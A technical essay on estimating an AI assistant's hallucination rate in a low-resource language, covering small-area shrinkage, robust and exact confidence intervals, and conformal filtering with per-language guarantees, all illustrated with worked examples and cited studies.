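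They then reanalysed a real trial of the drug vemurafenib, in which none of the 10 patients with colorectal cancer had responded. When this group was analysed separately, the estimated response rate was about 1%, with a 0.8% probability that it was above 15%. The hierarchical model raised these figures to about 10% and 26%, mainly because patients with other cancers had responded.

Other studies suggest that this result is not specific to the simulation. Jin, Riviere and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials*, also write that borrowing tends to increase false positives, but also to make real effects easier to detect if the drug works in most baskets. In *Borrowing of information across patient subgroups in a basket trial* (2019), however, borrowing produced fewer false positives than separate analyses when the drug worked in no basket,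 because data from the other baskets correctly suggested that it was inactive.

How well borrowing appears to work therefore depends heavily on the test case. *Basket trials in oncology*, a systematic review, defines a trial's overall false-positive rate as the chance that at least one cancer type passes when the drug works in none of them. Borrowing does well by this measure because the true result is the same for every cancer type. An evaluator who simulated 40 languages with similar hallucination rates would get equally reassuring results but would learn little about what happens when one language differs from the rest.

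### Languages that are likely to be missed

Since the bias is proportional to the distance from the prediction, the languages most at risk are those with few labels and a problem that the linking model doesn't include. Kawano and colleagues note that a wrong linking model does the most damage in small groups, which borrow the most.

An unusual script is one possible cause. If a model splits L's words into many more tokens than it does words in other languages, it might confuse names or lose track of long passages. L's share of the training data would not reflect this problem, and if few other languages have it, the regression can't be used to estimate its effect.

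Most of the training text in a small language might also come from a single website, whereas a large language has text from many publishers. If that site consisted of poor machine translations, the assistant could learn the same false statements from thousands of pages. L would appear to have plenty of data, so the model would predict a low hallucination rate.

A covariate can mislead in this way even if it works well for other languages. Suppose the covariate is the amount of training data, and adding it changes the model's prediction for L from 10% to 6% and reduces the standard deviation between languages from 4 points to 3. L's interval is then 2% to 14%, further from the true 30% than before. The better the covariate fits the other languages, the less weight the model gives to L's own labels.

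Even the direction of training data's effect is unclear. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, had models write biographies in 19 languages and checked them against Wikipedia. Hallucination rates varied, especially between high- and low-resource languages. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues, however, found no correlation with resources across their 30 languages. They also found that the gap between small and large models widened as the number of supported languages increased. A relationship between training data and hallucination estimated from one assistant may therefore be wrong for another.

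Using a machine judge as the covariate creates a different risk, because the judge may have learned the same false statements as the assistant. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* notes that judges are particularly inconsistent in low-resource languages and that models tend to favour their own outputs. In the earlier example, the predicted rate was 2% plus 0.8 times the share of answers the judge flagged. If the judge missed most of L's false answers and so flagged only 10% of its answers, the predicted rate would be 10%, and a standard deviation of 3 points would give an interval of 6% to 17%. The judge's scores and the results from other languages would seem to be two independent reasons to trust the assistant in L, although neither contains much information about the failure.

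L is also easier to miss if it has no close relatives among the 40 languages. With the family effects described earlier, four relatives that also showed error rates of 30% would raise L's estimate to about 20%, with an interval from 14% to 26%, so L would not pass the 20% limit. Four unrelated languages with the same rates would not raise L's family effect.

### The case for borrowing

Shrinkage reduces the total error even when it makes the estimate for L worse. Suppose each of the other 39 languages has 20 labels and a rate near 10% that fits the linking model. Their typical error falls from 6.7 points with direct estimates to 3.4 with shrinkage, while L's rises from 10.2 to 17.4. The sum of squared errors over all 40 languages falls by almost 60%, although L's own squared error nearly triples. This is an improvement for someone who wants a good overall picture of the 40 languages, but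 probably not for someone deciding whether speakers of L can rely on the assistant.

Direct estimates also raise false alarms. If the evaluator investigated every language with an observed rate above 20%, they would catch L in 76% of samples, but they would also investigate, on average, one or two of 39 languages with a true rate of 10%.

Requiring each language to pass using only its own labels is safer for L but makes it much harder for the other languages to pass. The next table shows the chance that a language with 20 labels has an interval whose upper end is below 20%.

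| Method | True rate 10% | True rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact interval, own labels | 12% | Under 0.1% |
| Fay–Herriot, variance from own labels | Over 99% | 61% |
| Fay–Herriot, pooled variance | 96% | 24% |

With the exact interval, about 34 of 39 sound languages would fail, and their speakers would have to wait for more labels before using an assistant that already met the limit. The pooled variance is a reasonable compromise for some purposes, but a 24% chance of passing a language with a true rate of 30% is hard to accept if false answers could cause serious harm.

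Daniells and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they drew each basket's true response rate at random, either below 15% or between 35% and 50%. The hierarchical model was right about all five baskets in 63% of simulated trials, compared with 58% for separate analyses. It detected 88% of active baskets, compared with 81% for separate analyses. But it also doubled the chance of approving at least one inactive basket, from about 6% to 12%.

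The gains from borrowing can also be largest where they are most needed. In one PRISM sample, Kawano and colleagues found that borrowing reduced the average interval width from 15 points to 7 on the 100-point scale for the quarter of groups with the least precise direct estimates. These groups also had the lowest user satisfaction, so precise estimates were especially useful. Kawano and colleagues had good information for predicting satisfaction and about 108 labels per group, so their estimates depended less on the linking model than L's would with 20 labels. But they did not report coverage separately for this quarter, and groups with unusually low satisfaction are the ones whose satisfaction a poor linking model would overestimate.

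## Checking for hidden failures and limiting the borrowing

The bias in L's shrunken estimate depends on L's true rate, so the evaluator can't calculate it, but they can look for signs that the linking model fits L badly. Most of these checks use labels the evaluator already has.

### Comparing the two estimates

The easiest check is to publish each language's direct estimate next to its shrunken one. The table adds two invented languages, M and N, which also have a predicted rate of 10%.

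| | L | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors / labels | 6 / 20 | 2 / 20 | 60 / 200 |
| Direct estimate | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Exact interval | 12% to 54% | 1% to 32% | 24% to 37% |
| Shrunken estimate | 12.6% | 10% | 22% |
| Fay–Herriot interval | 5% to 20% | 3% to 17% | 17% to 27% |
| Standardized distance | 1.8 | 0 | 3.9 |

A reader who saw only the shrunken estimates would think L and M were about equally reliable, although L had three times as many errors. N's shrunken estimate lies outside the exact interval from its own labels, which suggests that the linking model is wrong about N. N has 200 labels, so the evaluator can report its direct interval instead. L's two intervals overlap, so its labels aren't enough to tell whether the model is also wrong about L.

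The last row measures how surprising each direct estimate is under the model:

standardized distance = (direct estimate − predicted rate) / √(σ² + d)

For L, this is 20 points divided by 11 points, or about 1.8. If the linking model were right for all 40 languages, about three of them would be at least this far from their predictions by chance, so L's result is not a cause for concern.

This version of the check is rather lenient, because L's high error count also increases d. If the evaluator calculates d from the predicted rate of 10% instead, the denominator falls to 7.8 points and the distance rises to 2.6. But the normal approximation then makes L's count look less likely than it is, because counts of rare errors are skewed. Suppose true rates follow a beta distribution with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 4 points. The chance of 6 or more errors in 20 is then 2.7% for each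 language, so about one language among 40 should have that many.

### How many labels would expose L

An evaluator who investigates every language with a distance above 2 will needlessly investigate about one in 40 sound languages. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers the chance of any false alarm among 40 sound languages to about 5%. The table shows how often L would exceed each threshold if its true rate were 30%.

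| Labels in L | Distance if exactly 30% are errors | Chance of exceeding 2 | Chance of exceeding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 | 39% | 5% |
| 50 | 2.6 | 78% | 32% |
| 100 | 3.3 | 97% | 62% |
| 130 | 3.5 | 99% | 80% |

With 20 labels, the stricter check would almost always miss a language with three times the predicted error rate. Detecting such a language four times out of five would take about 130 labels. Even with that many, the Fay–Herriot interval would nearly always exclude the true rate, so the check can reveal a failure long before there are enough labels to correct the estimate.

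Refitting the model without L makes the check slightly stronger, because an unusual language inflates the spread used to judge it. In the earlier example, leaving L out reduced the standard deviation between languages from 4 points to about 2.7. With 20 labels, L's distance rises only from 1.8 to 1.9, because sampling error makes up most of the denominator. With 130 labels, it rises from 3.5 to just over 4.

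Averaging the gaps of languages that might share a problem can help more. Suppose four languages with the same script each have 20 labels and an observed rate of 25%, 15 points above the predicted rate. Each language's distance is only about 1.4, but the average of four independent gaps has half the standard deviation of a single gap, so the group's distance is about 2.9. Averaging won't help if L is the only language with its script.

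### Collecting more labels where the estimates disagree

The evaluator can use a loose rule to choose languages for further labelling and then judge them on new labels alone. Suppose they draw 60 fresh answers in L and conclude that it is failing if at least 13 are hallucinated. They would reach that conclusion only about 3% of the time if L's true rate were 12.6%, the shrunken estimate, and 94% of the time if it were 30%. They don't need to correct for having looked at 40 languages, because they chose L before seeing the new labels. If they follow up several languages, they need to correct only for the number they follow up.

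A reasonable rule for the first stage is to follow up any language whose direct and shrunken estimates differ by more than 10 points. With 20 labels and a predicted rate of 10%, a language is followed up if it has 5 or more errors, the same threshold that flagged L in 76% of samples earlier. The two stages together would find L about 72% of the time and would require roughly 150 extra labels in total across the languages followed up.

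Most of the remaining failures would go unnoticed because the first 20 answers happened to contain 4 errors or fewer, and comparing estimates can't reveal a problem that isn't visible in the sample. So the evaluator could also collect extra labels in languages that are concerning for other reasons, such as an unusual script or training text from a single website, even if their first results look good.

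### Cross-validation for choosing a model

The checks so far each cover one language. An evaluator also has to choose between linking models, and changing the covariate alone moved L's estimate from 12.6% to 17.5%. Kawano and colleagues developed a form of cross-validation that can compare direct and shrunken estimates using only the labelled sample.

The procedure randomly divides each group's labels into several folds. It fits a candidate method to all but one fold, compares the resulting estimate with the plain average of the labels in the remaining fold, and repeats this for every fold. The average squared difference, called the naive score, greatly overstates the estimate's error because the held-out averages are noisy. With 20 labels and five folds, each fold contains 4 answers, so the error rate measured in a fold can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If the true rate is 10%, a rate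 measured from 4 answers has a standard deviation of 15 points, while the typical error of the shrunken estimate is only about 3.4 points.

An earlier correction removes the noise that comes from dividing the sample into folds. But all the folds come from one sample, so if it contains too many errors by chance, the held-out folds will too, on average. Kawano and colleagues show that this leaves a bias of

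remaining bias = d × (1 − 2ρ)

where ρ measures how closely the candidate follows the direct estimate. It is 1 for the direct estimate itself, 0 for a method that ignores the labels, and approximately γ for the Fay–Herriot model.

For L, d is 0.0105 and γ is 0.13. The score is therefore 0.0105 too low for the direct estimate and about 0.0077 too high for the Fay–Herriot estimate. If the linking model is right, the true average squared errors are 0.0105 for the direct estimate and 0.0014 for the Fay–Herriot estimate. Without a further correction, the direct estimate would look better even though its squared error is more than seven times as large. The new score removes this bias by subtracting d and adding twice the estimated covariance between the candidate and the direct estimate.

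Kawano and colleagues tested the score on the PRISM satisfaction ratings. The seven candidates were the direct estimate and two versions of each of three other methods, one using the machine judge alone and the other using the judge plus information about each response. On a single sample, the score ranked all seven in the same order as their true errors. It also correctly showed when nesting groups within language models helped and when it hurt.

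They then compared four ways of validating the candidates over 100 samples, all with the same total number of labels. Two of these held out some of the labels as a separate test sample.

| Validation method | True error of the chosen candidate | Rank correlation with the true order | Reported error / true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected cross-validation | 1.54 points | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Naive cross-validation | 1.53 points | 0.88 | 4.00 |
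| Half the labels held out | 1.56 points | 0.78 | 2.59 |
| One fifth held out | 1.68 points | 0.62 | 3.54 |

Naive cross-validation chose equally good candidates, so the correction matters mainly for reporting the size of the error. An evaluator who believed the naive figure would think the estimates were four times worse than they were and might pay for unnecessary labels. The ratio of 1.07 is an average, though. In the single-sample example, the chosen candidate's error was 1.09 points according to the score, but its true error averaged 1.53 points over repeated samples.

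The score can also be good when one language is failing, because it adds up errors over groups. In the earlier example of one failing language among 40, shrinkage reduces the combined error but makes L's estimate worse. Even a perfectly accurate score would therefore favour shrinkage, whether the evaluator weights the languages equally or by their share of traffic.

Reporting the score for L alone would add little, because it would mostly reflect the gap between 30% and 12.6%, which the evaluator has already seen. The score is also misleading for a language with no errors among its labels. Every held-out rate is then 0% and every correction is zero, so a direct estimate of 0% appears perfect.

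### What different limits do to L

Since the checks can miss L, the evaluator may want a method that does less damage when the linking model is wrong. The table shows the results of applying several such methods to L's 6 errors in 20, using a predicted error rate of 10% and a standard deviation between languages of 4 percentage points.

| Method | 95% interval for L | What has 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
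| Fay–Herriot | 5% to 20% | The average over languages, if the linking model is right |
| Robust empirical Bayes | 0% to 26% | The average over languages, even if their rates are not normally distributed |
| Mixture, with 5% of languages unusual | 8% to 40% | The average over languages, if the mixture is right |
| Constant coverage | 10% to 47% | L itself, if sampling errors are normal |
| Exact interval, own labels | 12% to 54% | L itself |

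A simpler option is to cap how far an estimate may move. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris proposed such a rule in the early 1970s. With a cap of one standard error, L's estimate can fall by at most 10.2 points, to 19.8% instead of 12.6%. The average bias then can't exceed the average standard error, which is about 10 points for L, compared with 17.4 points without the cap. But the cap worsens the estimate for a language whose true rate is low and whose sample rate happened to be high. If L's true rate were 10%, its capped estimate would be almost 10 points too high. The rule also doesn't provide a new interval, so the evaluator needs one from another method.

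### Allowing for unusual languages

The Fay–Herriot model's normal distribution makes a language like L almost impossible. A heavy-tailed distribution, such as Student's t, makes large differences more probable. A mixture does the same by explicitly assuming that most languages follow the linking model and a few don't.

Suppose 95% of languages have rates that follow the beta distribution used earlier, and the other 5% are unusual, with any rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. Six errors in 20 have a probability of 1.8% in an ordinary language and 4.8% in an unusual one. The probability that L is unusual therefore rises from 5% to

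0.05 × 4.8% / (0.05 × 4.8% + 0.95 × 1.8%) = 12%

L has a 12% chance of being unusual. The estimate for L is 15.3% if it is ordinary and 31.8% if it is unusual, which gives a weighted average of about 17%. The interval changes much more than the estimate, because a 12% chance of being unusual is enough to raise the interval's upper end to 40%.

| Assumed share of unusual languages | Estimate for L | 95% interval |
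|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 8% to 24% |
| 1% | 16% | 8% to 26% |
| 5% | 17% | 8% to 40% |
| 10% | 19% | 8% to 44% |

The mixture barely changes the intervals for ordinary languages. For one with 2 errors in 20, the upper end stays at about 18% when the assumed share of unusual languages rises from zero to 5%. This makes the mixture an attractive remedy for L, but L's interval depends on the assumed share, which 40 languages can barely estimate. Among 40 languages, a 1% share means an average of 0.4 unusual languages and a 5% share means an average of 2, and the choice between these shares determines whether L's interval contains 30%. An evaluator who uses a mixture should publish results for several shares.

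Some methods use the data to choose the amount of protection. *Adaptively Robust Small Area Estimation* (2021) does this with a tuning parameter, but its proofs assume that the number of areas grows without limit. Forty languages may be too few for those results to apply.

### Dynamic borrowing

Dynamic borrowing methods borrow less when the groups' data disagree. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (Yavuz and Kaplan, 2026) applies the idea to school tests. The main US assessment, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, doesn't publish an average for a group with fewer than 62 students. In some years, this rule has left American Indian and Alaska Native students without a published result in more than 40 states.

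A standard small-area model assumes that characteristics such as race or school-meal eligibility have the same effect on scores in every state, and gives each state one overall adjustment. Yavuz and Kaplan let each effect vary between states, with a separate variance for each characteristic. The less an effect varies, the more the model borrows from other states to estimate it, so it could borrow heavily for school-meal eligibility but little for racial gaps.

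They simulated students whose scores matched published results for eighth-grade mathematics. They drew 100 samples from ten states that resembled the rest of the country and 100 from ten that did not, then estimated average scores for racial groups with fewer than 62 sampled students. Scores ran from 0 to 500, with a standard deviation of 40.

| States | Model | Average coverage | Typical error |
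|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Standard | 72% | 6.3 points |
| Similar | Dynamic borrowing | 93% | 13.6 points |
| Dissimilar | Standard | 50% | 8.4 points |
| Dissimilar | Dynamic borrowing | 93% | 13.5 points |

Dynamic borrowing made the intervals far more trustworthy but the estimates much less accurate, roughly doubling the typical error in the similar states. For Asian students in Arizona, with about 25 in each sample, coverage rose from 69% to 96%, while the typical error rose from 4.3 to 8.2 points. The standard model did badly even though Yavuz and Kaplan generated the data with the same effects in every state, as that model assumes.

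The method would probably help less if L were the only failing language. It estimates a single variance for each characteristic's effect across all the languages. If answer length, for example, has a similar effect in the other 39 languages, the estimated variance will be small and the model will pull L's effect towards theirs. The method also needs individual labels, and 20 are too few to estimate several separate effects for L.

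### Robust empirical Bayes intervals

*Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* keeps the shrunken estimate but widens its interval to allow for bias. Among all distributions of group effects with a given variance, the method finds the one that would produce the lowest average coverage, then makes the interval wide enough for average coverage to reach 95% even in that case. The recommended version also estimates the distribution's kurtosis, a measure of how heavy its tails are, and this can make the interval narrower.

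The paper shows that ordinary empirical Bayes intervals can have average coverage as low as 74% when the effects are not normally distributed. The risk is greatest when groups' own data get little weight. As a rule of thumb, average coverage falls by less than 5 points if that weight is at least 30%. L's weight is 13%. If every language had that weight, average coverage could be as low as about 86%. At an observed rate of 30%, L would need about 56 labels to reach a weight of 30%.

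For L, the robust interval based only on the variance is 12.6% ± 13 points, compared with ± 7.3 points for the ordinary interval. It runs from about 0% to 26%, so it still misses a true rate of 30%. The guarantee allows this because it applies only to average coverage. The groups with too little coverage are roughly the same ones whose estimates shrinkage makes less accurate.

When the normal assumption is right and a group's own data have a weight of at least 10%, the recommended robust interval is at most about 11% longer than the ordinary one. In simulations with 100 groups and normal errors, ordinary intervals had average coverage of only about 79% in the least favourable settings, while the robust ones stayed above 91%. Fogliato and colleagues used this approach for the intervals in their language-model benchmarks.

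The paper suggests adding a characteristic such as gender to the regression if coverage might differ systematically between men and women. Similarly, an evaluator could add script to protect the average coverage of languages that share a script. If L were the only language with its script, the regression would fit L's direct estimate exactly, so L would borrow nothing from other languages.

Because readers may be tempted to look only at the worst results, an extension widens the intervals so that they have the stated average coverage among groups whose direct estimates fall in a chosen range, such as languages with observed rates above 20%. This would be useful for a report on the worst-looking languages as a whole, but it still wouldn't guarantee coverage for L.

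### Intervals that keep coverage for each language

Yu and Hoff use other groups' data in a way that cannot reduce any one group's coverage if sampling errors are normally distributed. A confidence interval contains every candidate rate that the data don't reject. The usual 95% interval excludes a candidate rate if the direct estimate is in the lowest or highest 2.5% of the results expected at that rate. Yu and Hoff keep the total at 5% but divide it unevenly between the low and high ends, with a split that depends on the candidate rate.

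For candidate rates well above L's predicted 10%, the method assigns nearly all of the 5% chance of rejection to unexpectedly low results. This rules out high rates more easily when the prediction is right, and the chance of rejecting L's true rate is still exactly 5% when it is wrong. The prediction must come only from the other 39 languages, so the evaluator refits the linking model for each language in turn, leaving that language out.

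L's interval is then 10% to 47%. It contains 30%, but borrowing has made it only about 8% narrower than the usual normal interval of 10% to 50%. A language with 2 errors in 20, exactly as predicted, would get an interval about 16% narrower than the usual one. A language with 12 errors in 20 would get an interval from 12% to 78%, instead of the usual 39% to 81%. The method would therefore make it much harder to show that this language was failing, although coverage would still be 95%.

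Protecting every group limits how much any method can shorten the intervals. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* cites a 1961 result implying that 95% intervals with this protection can be at most 15% shorter on average than the usual normal ones, even when the prediction is perfect. In simulations with known sampling variances, *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas* found reductions between 0.4% and 13.2%, depending mostly on how well the linking model predicted each area.

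The gains can be larger when researchers have to estimate the sampling variance from a few observations. In Yu and Hoff's radon data, the new intervals were narrower than the usual ones in 77 of 82 counties. The other five had moderate or large samples and averages somewhat far from those of the other counties. In a simulation based on these data, the new intervals were about as narrow on average as empirical Bayes intervals. *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas* extended the method to models with covariates and neighbouring areas. Across 196 counties in four states, the extended method made intervals 23% to 26% narrower on average.

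Those measurements were approximately normal after a log transformation, but hallucination labels are yes or no. The paper leaves extending the method to such data for future work. Until evaluators have tested a version for error counts, the exact binomial interval is the safer choice for L, and it is only about 5 points wider.

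## Filtering answers with a guarantee for each group

Based on L's own labels, the assistant's hallucination rate in L could be anywhere from 12% to 54%, a range too wide for most release decisions. A developer who wants to offer the assistant in L anyway can remove doubtful statements before users see them. Conformal prediction gives a rule for how strict this filter must be.

### Removing doubtful claims

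In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced a method called conformal factuality. They had GPT-4 split each of its answers into separate claims, and gave every claim a confidence score. They then deleted the claims that scored below a threshold, and had GPT-4 merge the rest into a shorter answer. They chose the threshold using answers in which they had labelled every claim by hand.

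For each labelled answer, the developer finds the lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims, which is the score of its highest-scoring false claim. If the answer has no false claims, this value is zero. The developer then sorts the values of the n labelled answers from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

k = target × (n + 1), rounded up

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the highest false-claim scores in L's 6 hallucinated answers, one per answer, are 0.35, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62, 0.81 and 0.93. The values for the other 14 answers are zero. For a 90% target, k is 0.9 × 21 = 18.9, rounded up to 19. The 19th-smallest value is 0.81, so the filter deletes every claim in L that scores 0.81 or less. A target of 80% would give a threshold of 0.55, and 95% would give 0.93.

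If a new answer in L is exchangeable with the 20 labelled ones, its value is equally likely to have any rank among the 21. With probability 19/21, or about 90.5%, that value is no higher than the 19th labelled value, and the filter removes all of the answer's false claims. The guarantee therefore applies to whole answers, at least 90% of which contain no false claims after filtering.

This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the scores. Mohri and Hashimoto's most useful scores came from having GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counting how many contained the claim. If most of L's training text came from one unreliable website, the assistant might repeat the same false claim all five times, and the claim would score highly. The labelled answers would then push the threshold up, so the guarantee would still hold, but the filter would delete many true claims along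 with the false ones.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on three datasets of 50 questions each. Before filtering, only about a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies contained no false claims. The filter raised this to about 80% by deleting roughly half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share of answers with no false claims from 78% to 93% by deleting about a quarter of the claims. The researchers labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. Such errors would matter in L too, because the guarantee covers only the false claims that annotators recognise.

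### An average over users

If the developer sets one threshold from labelled answers in all 40 languages, the 90% guarantee applies to coverage (the share of filtered answers without false claims) across the whole mix of traffic. Because L has only 1% of the traffic, overall coverage is still 90% if coverage is 60% in L and 90.3% in the other languages.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found this kind of unevenness in biographies by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They allowed up to three false claims in each biography and used a language model with Wikipedia passages to label the claims. With a single threshold, coverage was lower for people whose Wikipedia pages had fewer views. People whose pages had fewer than 100 views in a month accounted for only 1.5% of the biographies, so even very low coverage for them would have had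 little effect on the average.

The simplest remedy, called Mondrian conformal prediction, is to set a separate threshold for each language using that language's own labels. In *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, Zerva and Martins (2023) found that coverage differed between language pairs, so they used this method to set intervals around estimates of translation quality.

### How many labels each language needs

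With 8 labels and a 90% target, k is 8.1 rounded up to 9. There is no 9th value, so the filter can guarantee the target only by deleting everything. A 90% target therefore needs at least 9 labelled answers in L, a 95% target at least 19, and a 99% target at least 99.

These are the smallest samples for which the guarantee is meaningful, but they don't make it reliable for the one threshold the developer uses. The 90% is also an average over all the samples of 20 answers the developer might have drawn. Some of those samples happen to contain few high-scoring false claims, so they give a threshold that is too low.

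Suppose realized coverage is the share of all future answers in L that one particular threshold leaves without false claims. With 20 labels and a 90% target, it falls below 80% if at least 19 of the 20 labelled answers come from the 80% of L's answers that are easiest to make safe. The chance of this is

20 × 0.8¹⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8²⁰ = 6.9%

| Labels in L | Standard deviation of realized coverage | Chance that it is below 80% |
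|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.0 points | 13% |
| 20 | 6.3 points | 7% |
| 50 | 4.1 points | 2% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 0.2% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | Under 0.1% |

These chances apply to languages where more than 20% of unfiltered answers contain a false claim. In a language with a lower share, coverage can't fall below 80% even without a filter. If all 40 languages had a share as high as L's may be and had 20 labels each, about three of them would have realized coverage below 80%, and the developer would not know which ones.

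In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) argue that users of small samples need a statement about the single threshold they have. For L, the strictest threshold the labels define is the highest of the 20 values, 0.93. Its realized coverage is at least 86% with 95% confidence. To state at least 90% coverage with the same confidence, a developer would need 29 labelled answers, and to state at least 95%, 59. The same numbers apply to error-free labels without a filter, because a threshold at the highest value removes every false claim from the labelled answers.

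### Separate thresholds in African languages

The evidence on how these methods work across languages comes from classification and multiple choice, where outputs are much easier to check than in free text. Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, trained a small classifier to sort news articles in 16 languages spoken in Africa, including English, into seven topics. For each article, conformal prediction gives a set of topics that should contain the right one 90% of the time. If the set has exactly one topic, the system assigns it automatically. Otherwise, a person decides.

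| | Pooled threshold | Somali's own threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Somali sets that contain the right topic | 77.5% | About 90% |
| Somali articles that go to a person | 9.5% | 42.9% |
| Automatic Somali topics that are correct | 79.5% | 94.4% |

With the pooled threshold, coverage over all languages was 90.2%, which met the guarantee. But about 19% of all Somali articles received a wrong automatic topic, almost twice the intended limit of 10%. Using a separate threshold for each language brought coverage in every language to between 89.1% and 91.0%, but people had to handle more than four times as many Somali articles.

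The researchers also reduced the number of labels per language. With 20 labels, average coverage was 90.4%, with a standard deviation of about 6 points across random samples. The standard deviation fell to 3 points with 100 labels and 2 points with 200, closely matching the theoretical values above. They recommend 100 to 200 labels per language.

The labelled examples also have to resemble the inputs the system will receive. When Vangala and Navya set thresholds on one official part of a collection of African tweets and tested them on another, coverage for Moroccan Arabic was only 79.8%, compared with 90% when they mixed the two parts and divided them at random. Claim filters have the same weakness. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that the guarantee could fail when the test questions differed from the labelled ones or when the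 supplied documents contained distracting material. A filter for L based on translated exam questions might therefore fail on the questions L's speakers actually ask.

### Groups that overlap

Separate thresholds work when each answer belongs to one group, but a developer may want guarantees for L, for medical questions and for rural users, and one answer can belong to all three. Cherian and colleagues handle this with a regression that predicts the threshold from group memberships:

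threshold = base value + effect of each group the answer belongs to

Ordinary regression predicts an average, whereas this one predicts a quantile, such as the value that 90% of answers don't exceed. For a 90% target, the penalty is 0.9 for each unit by which a labelled answer's value lies above its predicted threshold, and 0.1 for each unit by which it lies below. Suppose L has 20 labelled answers. Raising L's effect slightly lowers the total penalty at a rate of 0.9 for each answer above the threshold and raises it at a rate of 0.1 for each answer below. The two balance when 2 answers are above and 18 are below, since 0.9 × 2 = 0.1 × 18, so the threshold covers 90% of L's labelled answers.

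The same balance has to hold for every other group in the regression, whether or not the groups overlap. To extend this from the labelled answers to a new one, the method includes the new answer in the regression and tries different possible values for it. If the answers are exchangeable, the resulting filter has 90% coverage within each group, with a small random adjustment to make the figure exact. In the biography test, coverage was close to the target for both popular and obscure subjects, because the filter kept more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones.

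The guarantee covers only the groups that the developer names. Suppose a fifth of the questions in L are medical. If coverage is 70% for medical questions in L and 95% for the rest, L's overall coverage is 90%. Guarantees for "L" and for "medical questions" would not rule this out, so the developer would have to add "medical questions in L" as a third group, with its own labels.

Guaranteeing coverage for more groups therefore takes more labels. Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, fit a single regression for all future cases and prove that the error in a group's realized coverage shrinks with the square root of the average number of labels per group. Halving the error takes four times as many labels. Their general bound limits the coverage error multiplied by the group's share of the traffic. With 2,000 labels across all languages, one term of the bound alone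 is about 0.06 at 95% confidence. Dividing by L's 1% share gives a possible error of 600 percentage points, so the bound provides no information about L.

### Conditional Factuality Control

Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, apply the same kind of regression to a different output. Their method, Conditional Factuality Control (CFC), draws several answers to each question and has a second model, the verifier, score them. It returns the answers whose scores meet a threshold, with the aim of including at least one correct answer. The threshold depends on characteristics of the question, such as how difficult it appears from the verifier's scores.

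They tested it on trivia questions (TriviaQA), split into two groups, and school mathematics problems (GSM8K), split into five difficulty levels. The worst group below is the one with the lowest coverage. The "adjusted" version aims slightly higher than the stated target.

| Test and target | Method | Overall coverage | Worst group | Answers returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, 80% | One threshold | 80.0% | 65.1% | 1.4 |
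| Trivia, 80% | Regression without conformal step | 79.6% | 76.3% | 1.7 |
| Trivia, 80% | CFC | 76.2% | 65.4% | 1.2 |
| Trivia, 80% | CFC, adjusted | 80.1% | 76.3% | 1.7 |
| Mathematics, 95% | One threshold | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.7 |
| Mathematics, 95% | Regression without conformal step | 94.9% | 88.5% | 4.0 |
| Mathematics, 95% | CFC | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.4 |
| Mathematics, 95% | CFC, adjusted | 95.2% | 88.8% | 4.6 |

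Letting the threshold vary clearly helped the worst group, but most of the gain came from the regression rather than the conformal step. In a simulation with 10,000 labelled questions, the conformal step did raise the worst group's coverage from 84.3% to 88.7%, against a target of 90%. In the real tests, the basic version also cut each set short after its best-scoring answer, which probably explains why its coverage on trivia was below 80%. On mathematics, a rule that returned one answer covered 96.4% of questions overall and 86.5% in the worst group, so the conformal methods gained little from returning more.

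None of these groups is a language, although a developer could add an indicator for L to the regression. The adjusted version has a certificate that applies, with high probability, to the threshold in use. But Ye and colleagues state the certificate for coverage over all questions together, so coverage in L could still be well below the target.

Methods that return sampled answers also have a limit on coverage. If none of the assistant's samples is correct for 15% of questions in L, no threshold can give more than 85% coverage. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) therefore restricts its guarantee to questions where at least one sample matches the reference answer. In a language where the assistant performs poorly, that condition could exclude many questions.

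### Keeping the promise by deleting answers

A filter can meet its target without making the answers users see more reliable. Suppose 30% of L's answers contain a false claim, and the developer deletes two thirds of all answers at random. About 30% of the remaining answers still contain a false claim, but these make up only about 10% of all answers. Coverage is therefore about 90%, because an empty answer contains no false claims.

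Real filters delete claims more sensibly, but they can still leave very little. In an example from Cherian and colleagues, a filter with a 90% target deleted nearly all of an answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine, while a 63% target would have preserved almost all of it. Across their medical questions, filtering with a 90% target kept only 24% of claims on average when the scores came from repeated sampling. Learning a better combination of scores raised this to 39%.

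They also propose choosing a different target for each answer, so that users see at least 70% of the claims in most cases, and reporting that target with the answer. The reported probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and matched the observed frequencies well. A speaker of L would then get a fuller answer with an accurate warning about its reliability, instead of a short answer with a strong guarantee. However, each range of probabilities within L acts as a separate group, so 20 labels would leave only a few for each range.

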